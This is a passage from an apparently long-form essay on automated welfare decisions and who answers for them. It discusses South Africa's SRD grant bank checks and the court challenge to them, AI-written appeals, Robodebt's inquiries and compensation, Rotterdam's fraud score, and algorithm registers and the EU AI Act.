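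2. It obtains from the claimant's bank the total of that month's deposits.
3. If the deposits exceed R624, it refuses the grant for that month.

The bank check does not show why money arrived, so someone who borrows R700 for food can lose the grant. In Howson and colleagues' survey, one person's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes received payments through her child's account. Others had received a loan for food, money for a relative's medicine, or help getting to a job interview.

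Under regulation 6 of South Africa's *Regulations relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress*, a claimant has 90 days to appeal online, and a tribunal has another 90 days to decide. But the claimant may not submit new evidence on appeal, and the original application form has no space to explain a deposit. Howson and colleagues found that, in practice, an appeal repeats the check of the claimant's bank account. One woman had a labour department printout showing that her unemployment insurance had ended, but staff at the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) took no interest in it.

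From June to October 2022, claimants lodged roughly half a million to 1.5 million appeals a month against refusals for excess income, and every one failed. In the 2023/24 financial year, claimants lodged ten million appeals of all kinds and lost 98% of them. An appeal that repeats the original calculation will also reject people who were wrongly refused, so the failure rate does not support officials' claim that it was a success, the result of better checks catching people who did not qualify. In New York City, where claimants could bring evidence to a hearing, most of those who asked for one obtained relief.

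It is hard to establish how many refusals are wrong. Howson and colleagues judged that on average 76% of their respondents were eligible each month. But they had sought out poor people who had missed the grant, and they relied on what those people reported. They also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which has taken the government to court over the grant. The 76% is therefore not an error rate for all refusals. But SASSA was refusing about 8.5 million people a month in mid-2024, so even a 10% error rate would mean 850,000 wrong refusals monthly.

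### What the High Court decided

The institute and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, won their case in January 2025. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must extend step by step within its means. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that the rules shut out people whom the grant was meant for. The order dealt with almost every stage of a claim:

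- Claimants must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online, because many have no smartphone or live where the network is poor.
- The database checks are invalid. The judge found it absurd to expect claimants to keep the government's own records up to date.
- The bank checks are invalid because they treat every deposit as income. "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive.
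- Claimants may use new evidence on appeal. The government had conceded in court that the existing appeal was too narrow.
- SASSA must produce a plan to pay people it has already approved, since 10% to 15% of them were not getting their money each month.

The judge also ordered a plan to raise the grant and the income limit, both of which inflation had eroded. The government won on one point, so it may ask claimants about gifts and other money, as long as it does not count all of that money as income.

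Twala's further finding, that officials used the checks with the ulterior purpose of cutting the number of claimants, is more open to dispute. The National Treasury argued that such a large scheme needed safeguards against fraud and that no other method proved people's income as reliably. A bank check that cannot distinguish a loan from a wage will refuse eligible people, so the case against it does not depend on anyone's motive.

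It is also hard to tell how much the software reduced take-up. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, links a drastic fall in successful claims to the digital process. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules came in in April 2022, but those rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, and the monthly bank checks started only in June.

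### The appeal against the ruling

*Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reports that the judge let the government appeal, citing the case's complexity and seriousness. An appeal normally suspends such an order. The R624 limit and the monthly checks were still in use when the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

The government's lawyers told the court that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". They accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. The judges were doubtful about the online-only rule. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that one judge asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The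 government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and community outreach. The Treasury also warned that raising the grant and the income limit could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

The paralysis argument is a good reason not to have officials decide every claim from scratch, but a weaker reason to refuse new evidence on appeal. If officials spent ten minutes on each of ten million appeals, that would take about 1.7 million hours a year, or roughly 930 full-time staff. SASSA could reduce this by letting claimants label a deposit as a loan or as someone else's money, and sending only doubtful cases to an official. Some claimants would lie, so officials would have to check a sample. Many appeals also come from the same people month after month, so one proper answer could settle several.

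*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two groups' lawyers called a 33% database error rate and a 99% failure rate for appeals a "massive red flag". The error rate resembles an estimate from the grant's earliest version, which relied on databases alone, and SASSA has since said that it updates them more often. The failure rate is the better argument because it shows that claimants have almost no way to correct a mistake.

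*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the SRD grant until March 2028 and held back its plan for permanent income support, which it may have to revise if it loses the case.

### Appeals written with a language model

A claimant with a phone can now photograph a refusal letter, ask a language model what it means, and have an appeal ready in minutes. This helps most with understanding the decision and putting a case into words, where less educated claimants are likely to struggle. A model might also supply some of the encouragement that Suffolk County's appellants got from friends. It could do little to help a South African claimant, because the appeal process there does not allow for a letter arguing the case.

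British public bodies are already receiving many letters written with AI. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales noticed more complaints about adult and children's social services that were probably written with AI. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the British newspaper, quotes a Labour Party correspondence worker who estimated that AI had a part in half the emails received. People can produce a complaint in seconds, but staff need far longer to read and answer it. Researchers call this problem "agentic flooding", and TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* calls it "AI clog".

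These accounts measure the number of letters and the strain on staff, but not how many complaints are justified. The effort of writing used to deter people whether or not they had a good case. If many claimants with good cases had been giving up, some of the extra work is work that agencies should have been doing all along. But a longer queue also harms people who are waiting for a decision without money, and agencies can protect them by continuing payments during an appeal.

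Models can also weaken a good case by getting the law wrong. In 2023 a British taxpayer, Felicity Harber, appealed against an HMRC penalty and cited nine earlier rulings, all of them invented, apparently by a language model. The tribunal accepted that Harber had not known this, and rejected the appeal on its merits. Newer models can look up real rulings and make this mistake less often. Errors such as relying on last year's income limit are harder for a claimant to notice. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises them to ask people without a lawyer what checks they have made if a chatbot seems to have helped with their documents.

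Agencies could save time by asking for the disputed fact before the legal argument. A tenant's appeal might need only one sentence, saying that a cousin moved out in March, and something to prove it. A form that asks which fact is wrong would let an official find that sentence without reading four pages of case law. It would also help tenants who have no language model to help them write an appeal.

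## Who answers for an automated decision

A tenant may be refused rent money because the software counted the wages of a cousin who had moved out. If the tenant proves that the cousin left, they may win an appeal and get the money, but the appeal corrects only that decision. It doesn't establish why the software counted the wages, and nobody at the office has to explain it. The next tenant whose household record is out of date will probably be refused for the same reason.

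### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to mean little more than good or open government.

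This definition leaves out several things that governments call accountability. An agency that publishes its code is transparent, but it isn't accountable for the code unless a specific body examines it and can demand answers. An agency that consults claimants before buying software lets them influence the plan, whereas accountability concerns what the agency has already done. Consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself on television, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to do anything, but can report it to a parliament that can.

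Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum. All of them could take an interest in the rent office.

| Kind of forum | Who it might be | What it would mainly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliament or a local council, and behind them voters and journalists | Did the minister run the programme well? |
| Legal | A court or tribunal | Was the refusal lawful? |
| Administrative | An auditor, inspector or ombudsman | Is the system lawful, fair and worth its cost? |
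| Professional | A disciplinary body | Did this person meet the standards of the profession? |
| Social | Claimants' groups and charities | Does the office treat people decently? |

These forums apply different standards, so an office can satisfy its auditors and still lose in court. Doctors and many social workers also answer to a disciplinary body, but software designers usually don't, even though their choices may affect far more people.

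### One refusal and many hands

Suppose the cousin moved out in March but didn't tell the municipality until mid-April. The rent office copies the municipal register at the start of April and not again until July, so in June its software still lists the cousin as living in the flat and proposes a refusal. Five people had a part in that proposal.

| Who | What they did | What they can truthfully reply |
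|---|---|---|
| Minister | Approved a plan for faster decisions based on existing records | Officials said the plan was lawful |
| Policy lead | Wrote that the wages of everyone registered at the address count | The register was supposed to be up to date |
| Designer | Made the software use the office's copy of the register without asking the tenant | The rule mentioned only the register |
| Contractor | Built a link that copies the register every three months | The contract asked for that |
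| Caseworker | Approved the refusal in two minutes | The screen showed no warning, and 60 other claims were waiting |

Any of the people involved could have prevented the mistake, but none caused it alone. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens adds that officials often leave before anyone can see that their idea has worked badly, so the person who chose the quarterly copy may work somewhere else by the time a forum looks into the mistake.

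Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem. It can hold the whole organisation liable, as a court does when it orders the office to pay. This is quick, because nobody has to work out who did what, but the money comes from the public and the five people may not notice. It can make the person at the top answer for everything, as parliaments do with ministers, even if the minister had never heard of the quarterly copy. It can blame any member for what the whole organisation did, which seems unfair except in a small body such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. Bovens considers this the most morally adequate approach, but the forum has to reconstruct the whole history of the decision.

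### The moral crumple zone

A forum that is short of time may blame the person closest to the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming a human operator who had little control over the technology protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had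 ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began.

The caseworker who approved the decision to refuse the tenant is in a similar position. The decision carries the caseworker's name but not the designer's or the contractor's. A rule that an official must approve every refusal can therefore give the agency someone to blame without protecting the tenant much, as Green also warned.

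Elish's cases are accidents that made the news within hours. Errors in welfare software usually emerge slowly, and claimants are often the first to suffer for them. In Michigan and Australia, agencies accused claimants of fraud or debt for years before anyone looked for an official at fault. Those claimants had never seen the calculation, so they could not point to it as a nuclear plant operator could point to the instruments.

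### Whether software leaves a responsibility gap

A more radical view is that sometimes nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can open a "responsibility gap". In outline:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. Software that learns from data can behave in ways that its makers and users can neither foresee nor control.
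3. Such software can therefore cause harm for which it is fair to blame nobody.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for a risk score, since no designer chooses the exact weight that the software gives to a missed appointment. But people who can't predict what a system will do can still test it on a small group and stop if the results are bad. Rotterdam could have checked whether its fraud score picked out vulnerable groups too often, but never did. Officials are then to blame for using an untested system, a decision that was entirely under their control.

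The argument hardly applies to software that follows written rules. Robodebt spread annual pay evenly over fortnights because people had decided that it should. If nobody answered for the result, it must be because forums lacked the information or powers they needed, or didn't use them.

### The forums that missed Robodebt

Three forums had a chance to stop the scheme early. The first, the Australian cabinet's budget committee, approved it on 25 March 2015. The Department of Human Services was proposing the scheme, and the Department of Social Services had warned that the plan needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then told Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. Withnell himself took averaging out of the draft and added the assurance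 about how income would be assessed.

This deception doesn't fully explain the approval. The anti-corruption commission also found that by 25 March two of the officials Withnell had misled knew that the plan involved averaging and had come to believe that it needed no new law. Some of the scheme's developers honestly thought that the software would do what compliance officers had done before it, although it left out the officers' search for better evidence.

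The second forum was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who began investigating in January 2017 after press criticism. According to the anti-corruption commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the system continued for another two and a half years. The mistaken clearance probably did more harm than having no investigation, because the department could cite it against its critics.

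The third was the tribunal that heard individual appeals. From 2017 some of its members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to a higher level, where they would have become public, and kept using averages in other cases. The tribunal's rulings therefore decided individual cases without changing the scheme.

### What the inquiries found

Accountability came after a change of government in May 2022. The new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reports holding 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and obtaining more than 958,000 documents. Its July 2023 report had a sealed chapter that referred individuals to other bodies. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) lists the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal body, heads of departments and the public service commission among them. The resulting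 investigations had all ended by March 2026, when the government released the chapter.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of the 16 current and former officials it covers breached the public service's code of conduct, a total of 97 times. The breaches included lack of care and misleading others. Information Age's *Failure of government* attributes 72 of them to 10 officials whom the inquiry did not name. Four of the 12 still worked for the public service and received reprimands, fines or demotions. The other eight had left and were not punished, regardless of how much they had contributed, because SBS notes that there is no framework for punishing former employees.

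The anti-corruption commission initially decided not to investigate the six people referred to it, and began investigating only in April 2025. In March 2026 it reported that Withnell and Serena Wilson, both of whom had retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had brought the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister.

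The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, but the anti-corruption commission disagreed. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in Morrison's part of the budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and ministers relied on short summaries from the finance department, usually paying little attention to the full proposals. Morrison's department had approved the official form, which said that no new law was necessary. Morrison responded that "the departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong", Wilson and Brown report in *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*.

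This is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it leaves little political accountability. The anti-corruption commission accepted that a minister remains ultimately responsible for a cabinet proposal, even if not personally at fault. If ministers may rely on officials, and the officials were mostly mistaken rather than dishonest, nobody has to answer for the decision as a whole. Voters had removed Morrison's government by then, but voters in an election judge a government on its whole record.

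### Who bore the consequences

| Who | What a forum decided | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Four serving officials | They breached the code of conduct | Reprimands, fines or demotions |
| Eight former officials and agency heads | They breached the code of conduct | No formal sanction |
| Withnell and Serena Wilson | Serious corrupt conduct | Public findings, no prosecution |
| Morrison and three senior officials | No corrupt conduct | No sanction from the anti-corruption commission |
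| The Commonwealth | The scheme was unlawful | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, at public expense |

Some people appear in more than one row. By Bovens's definition, several people who received no formal sanction still faced consequences, because they had to testify in public and their reputations suffered. This looked like very little to people who had received false debts. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, although she had agreed to a payment plan. This left her unable to pay for her sick daughter's medical care. She called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

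*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports an employee's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the royal commission. If staff expect such treatment, they will tell future inquiries less.

The largest consequence was financial. The first settlement of the victims' class action distributed about A$112 million in 2022. The victims' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. The settlement also includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people stand to benefit, which would make the average payment A$3,800. People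 who chose a fixed sum should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the debts. According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the government plans to exempt the money from tax and from the income tests for benefits so that it doesn't take back part of the compensation.

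Although many people were involved, the inquiries could still find out who did what. They traced particular sentences in a draft to particular officials, eight years or more after the event. They mostly found incompetence. The anti-corruption commission blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from above and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, and pointed out that serious maladministration is not the same as corruption. The judge in the first class action had taken a similar view in 2021, writing that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

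The apparent gap therefore depends on what a forum examines. Few officials knew that the scheme was unlawful, but many could have found out by asking a competent lawyer, as their job required. A forum that punishes only dishonesty will miss them. The code-of-conduct inquiry examined care and diligence and found far more people at fault, but it had no power over most of them. Assembling the evidence also took a royal commission, which governments won't hold for something as routine as a quarterly copy of a register.

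### Checks before the harm

Investigations after a disaster are slow and expensive, which is a good reason to examine software before using it to make decisions. Bovens and Zouridis proposed several ways to do this in 2002, and most now have a counterpart.

| Proposal in 2002 | Closest practice today |
|---|---|
| Review the software consequences of new rules before introducing them | Impact assessments |
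| Have an audit office or a special supervisor inspect the systems | Algorithm audits and ombudsman investigations |
| Let officials depart from a rule that gives a plainly unjust result | Hardship clauses |
| Set up panels of citizens who use the service | Advisory councils of claimants |
| Put decision rules online for anyone to read | Algorithm registers |

An impact assessment is a set of questions that an agency answers before using a system: what it is for, which data it uses, whom it could harm and what the agency will do if that happens. It does most good if the answers affect what the agency must do. Otherwise, it can end up as a document that nobody reads. In Canada, federal agencies must complete a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from one to four, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

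The Netherlands has probably tried more of these remedies than any other country, but its record on compliance is poor. In 2022 its national audit office examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all the basic requirements. Two years later it surveyed 70 central government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. About 5% were in the public algorithm register, so citizens could learn little from the register at the time. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including experiments and harmless office tools, so the share of dangerous systems missing from the register may not have been 95%.

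Britain had similar trouble. In early 2024 the government required central departments to publish records of algorithms that affect the public. A year later, a parliamentary committee found only 33 records. Departments have added more since, but readers can't tell from a self-reported register what agencies have left out. The Dutch audits are more informative than the British register because an auditor with the right to inspect an agency's computers can find unreported algorithms.

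How much hardship clauses and citizen panels help also depends on who makes the final decision. The Dutch parliament added a general hardship clause to the benefits law only in 2020, after the childcare scandal had already ruined thousands of families. In Amsterdam, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the Smart Check fraud score, but the city didn't need the council's consent and tested the score anyway.

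An ombudsman's investigation is the remedy with the clearest record of both failure and success. The 2017 investigation cleared Robodebt after a senior official had concealed what the Ombudsman most needed to know. The 2025 investigation exposed in detail the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. An ombudsman who tests the software on sample cases, or reads the original legal advice and the instructions behind it, is harder to mislead than one who relies on a department's summary.

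### What Rotterdam's councillors knew

Bovens and Zouridis wanted elected representatives to check how designers had turned the law into software. Rotterdam fell far short of this. Its council is supposed to control the municipal executive, but between 2016 and 2023, a period that includes the whole life of the city's fraud score, the data systems of the department for work and income hardly ever appeared on the full council's agendas. In four of those eight years they did not appear at all. The subject came up mainly after a scandal or a critical report, and then usually moved to a committee.

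Councillors are part-time politicians, and most said they knew too little to question such systems. The aldermen had also divided responsibility for the systems among themselves. In 2017 the alderman in charge of the city's organisation told the council that this role covered the computer system, but not whether it paid a benefit correctly. The alderman for the policy area was responsible for that, but typically knew little about computers. One councillor objected that when many people share responsibility, effectively no one is responsible.

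In 2021, after auditors asked for more openness about the fraud score, the responsible alderman replied with separate documents on how the model worked, how re-examinations worked and how to treat people more humanely during them. Two data analysts then explained the model to councillors with a table of twelve apples, asking which would end up as apple sauce. They admitted that none of their sorting rules was flawless. This was a sensible way to explain a decision tree to beginners, but the session covered only the technique, so nobody discussed what happens to a welfare recipient whom the model misclassifies.

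In 2022 Rotterdam introduced an algorithm register, a human rights impact assessment and an external advisory board. These may well catch bad systems earlier. But the board reports to the aldermen, who run the systems, rather than to the council. A councillor who wants to know why the city flagged a constituent still has to understand the system well enough to ask the right question.

### New duties and looser limits

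The EU's AI Act will make some of these checks compulsory. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. An agency that uses one must:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, and send the results to a supervisory authority
- register its use of the system in an EU database
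- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

These duties, like the Act's right to an explanation, now start on 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. It also lets each member state decide whether public authorities can be fined, so in some countries an agency that ignores the duties may face little more than criticism.

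The Act's scope is a bigger problem than its timetable. It would probably cover a model like the Dutch tax authority's, which derived its risk factors from past cases, but probably not a European version of Robodebt, which, like Spain's BOSCO, would only apply rules that people had written. Either kind of software can produce a false debt, and the harm to the claimant is the same.

Britain has moved in the other direction. It used to limit fully automated decisions with serious effects in the same way as the EU's data protection law. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has permitted most of them as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. Supporters can point out that benefits agencies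 could already automate decisions if the law allowed it, and that many claimants gain from a quick answer. But the change relies more on claimants to notice a mistake and object afterwards, which few do.

Australia has concentrated on how officials advise ministers and deal with watchdogs. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that by February 2026 the government had carried out the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on budget proposals and on responses to the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. It thinks the most effective safeguard would be a written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to any proposal of this kind before ministers see it. Such an opinion would have stopped Robodebt at little expense.

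It would not have stopped the unlawful cancellations of unemployment payments, which began when Parliament changed the law but nobody updated the software. A general law on automated decisions could require agencies to recheck their systems whenever the rules change. The royal commission had recommended reform in this area, but in March 2026 Chaney (2026) was still calling for such a law, with compulsory safeguards and oversight, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.
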